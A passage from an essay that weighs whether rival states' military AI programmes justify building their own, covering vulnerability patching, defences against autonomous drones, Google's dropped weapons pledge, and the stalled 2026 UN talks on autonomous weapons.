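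In November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned that the capacity to weaponise AI is concentrated in two countries and a few companies (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). This could be consistent with the tracker's much higher count, because most of its 73 countries depend on others. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* points out that a middle power that builds its own military AI still needs foreign chips, models and cloud services. Most adopters are therefore better precedents for buying military AI than for leading its development.

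### Finding and repairing software flaws

A rival's ability to find software flaws gives a country good reason to develop the same ability, because defenders who find a flaw first can repair it. Suppose a widely used program has 100 flaws and a rival's model finds 60 of them. If the defenders' model independently finds 60 and they repair them all, the rival can still use about 24. If the two models tend to find the same flaws, the rival has even fewer left. But if the defenders keep the flaws secret to use in their own spying, the rival can still use all 60.

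The argument therefore supports finding and repairing flaws, but not hoarding them. It also doesn't show that each country must train its own model, since access to someone else's may be enough. Countries would need to find and repair flaws even without a rival state, because criminals exploit the same flaws, so a rival's progress mostly makes the work more urgent.

A government that starts from defence may end up building more than defences. In its white paper, China describes years of foreign hacking, lists defensive measures such as emergency response and tracing attackers, and then adds "deterrence against cyber conflicts" as an aim. Defences can deter attacks by making them pointless, but deterrence often means being able to retaliate, and a foreign government can't tell from the white paper which China means.

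### Answering an autonomous weapon

An army facing autonomous drones mainly needs to stop them. Jamming is little use against a drone that doesn't need an operator's signal, so the army needs guns, nets or interceptors, some of which must react faster than a person can. This is a good reason to build automatic defences against machines, but a drone that hunts enemy soldiers would not stop the incoming drones.

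Autonomous drones might still deter an attack, as supporters of matching the rival could reply, but so might drones with human operators, since they can also do a great deal of damage and enemies are deterred by the damage they expect. If jamming prevents that damage, the jamming is the reason for autonomy, as in Ukraine.

Hegseth's argument that "speed wins" is more serious, because a force that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't. It is persuasive when a missile is seconds away, but less so when the target is a bridge that will still be there in an hour. Many targets fall between these cases.

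The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules that fit this distinction fairly well. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). A state that accepted these rules could still defend itself automatically against missiles and drones, which is most of what it would need to do in response to a rival's autonomous weapons.

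### Whether one programme speeds up another

In April 2017 the US military set up Project Maven to speed up its adoption of machine learning. China published a national AI plan that July, and a few months later Vladimir Putin predicted that leadership in AI would be key to global dominance, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. This sequence is only weak evidence that each power was reacting to the last, since a national plan probably takes more than three months to write.

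Missile defence provides better evidence. Chinese analysts have long cited American missile defences as a main reason for enlarging China's arsenal, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*. Interceptors don't threaten cities, but they could leave China less able to retaliate, so even a defensive system can lead a rival to arm faster. Repairing software that both countries use is less provocative because Chinese users can install the same updates. But if the United States secured only its own networks while continuing to break into China's, China might well see the repairs the way it sees missile defence.

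Countries also seem to respond to the general trend in military AI, even when no single rival provokes them. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes countries developing military AI under "the imperative of matching global standards". A large power that fields a new system raises the standard for other countries, including its allies.

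### Google's weapons pledge

Companies have used the same reasoning. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work analysing drone footage for Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

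Amnesty International called the decision shameful and warned that AI could enable surveillance and killing on a vast scale. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. Bacciarelli's criticism is hard to answer, because Google made the pledge unilaterally and could end it the same way.

Google's reason is also about democracies in general. Even if the United States needs military AI, it doesn't follow that Google has to supply it. Project Maven continued with other contractors after Google left. Google could argue that its engineers would do the work better, but then it could not also argue that its participation adds little to the risk.

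The pledge would have been harder to keep a year later, when Hegseth required the "any lawful use" clause. Chatham House (2026) warns that close ties between AI companies and armed forces could increase distrust between states. A Chinese planner who sees Google working with the Pentagon has more reason to treat Google's civilian research as military.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, so a government doesn't need to cite its rivals to show that it may legally develop them. The ordinary laws of war still apply. Diplomats have discussed new rules for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

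By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties, had said they were ready to negotiate from a draft that government experts had been preparing, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a ban. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed that the November review conference in Geneva open negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian procedural objections, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

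The parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Ukraine, despite needing autonomous drones, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

If a weapon's legitimacy depended only on numbers, the positions of most states would count against these weapons. A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee. An earlier count in *The Political Landscape* (2025) found 129 states in favour of a binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided. These votes don't create a legal ban, but they make it hard for the states building such weapons to claim that they are generally accepted.

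Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, concludes that states care most about military advantage, innovation and great-power status, and that the consensus rule lets one great power block a decision. Some observers therefore want states to prepare for negotiations elsewhere. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines came about this way, without the United States, Russia or China. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can change what many states do, but its members may reconsider their membership when they feel threatened by a non-member.

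### Whether mutual restraint could remove the reason

An agreement to hold back helps a state only if it can trust its rivals to comply, and compliance is especially hard to check for autonomous weapons. The same drone can wait for an operator's decision or make its own, depending on its software, so its owner could change how it works with an update after an inspection. If cheating gave a military advantage, a state that kept the agreement might discover the cheating only after losing a battle. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) attributes the lack of agreement on AI weapons to this kind of fear.

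The objection is weaker when a state would gain little by cheating. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They arranged no inspections, but neither country had much to gain by handing that decision to a machine. Rules on testing systems and reporting accidents are similar, because a state benefits from following them even if its rival ignores them.

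On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The signatories promised common methods for evaluating risks, alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut models down. These promises would not stop an army from building an autonomous weapon. The French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron reported signatures from 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He wants access to markets to depend on accepting the principles, which would give companies a reason to comply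 even if their competitors did not.

On 23 November Guterres called for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures and a testing regime, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. If he is right that two countries hold most of the capacity to weaponise AI, an agreement between them would achieve more than one signed by all the others. But both have been moving away from even modest commitments. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 countries endorsed the final document of a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI, compared with about 60 at each of the two earlier summits. The United States and China did not endorse it.

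Governments that cite their rivals may also be helping to create the race they describe. Hegseth justifies American dominance by pointing to adversaries, and Chinese officials then cite America's pursuit of it. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in September that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026)). He doesn't speak for the government, but an American reader could easily take his statement as proof that Hegseth was right. China's appeal to global trends has a similar flaw, because China is large enough that its own programme is part of the trend.

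Some governments also have reasons other than rivalry to develop military AI. Iran and South Korea, for example, see unmanned systems partly as an answer to a shrinking number of recruits, according to Science|Business, and an agreement between rivals would not change that. Because the race is partly self-fulfilling, announcing a drive for dominance makes any later offer of restraint harder to believe, but it doesn't follow that one country could end the race by stopping.

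Rules that bind both countries could meet Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China. He made such rules less likely on 19 November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). Guardrails that cause little delay would also meet his condition, without requiring an agreement with Beijing. If China trails by the six to seven months that Epoch AI measured on cyber skills, a safety test that delayed American models by two months would still leave the United States four or five months ahead, unless China's armed forces have better models than its companies release.
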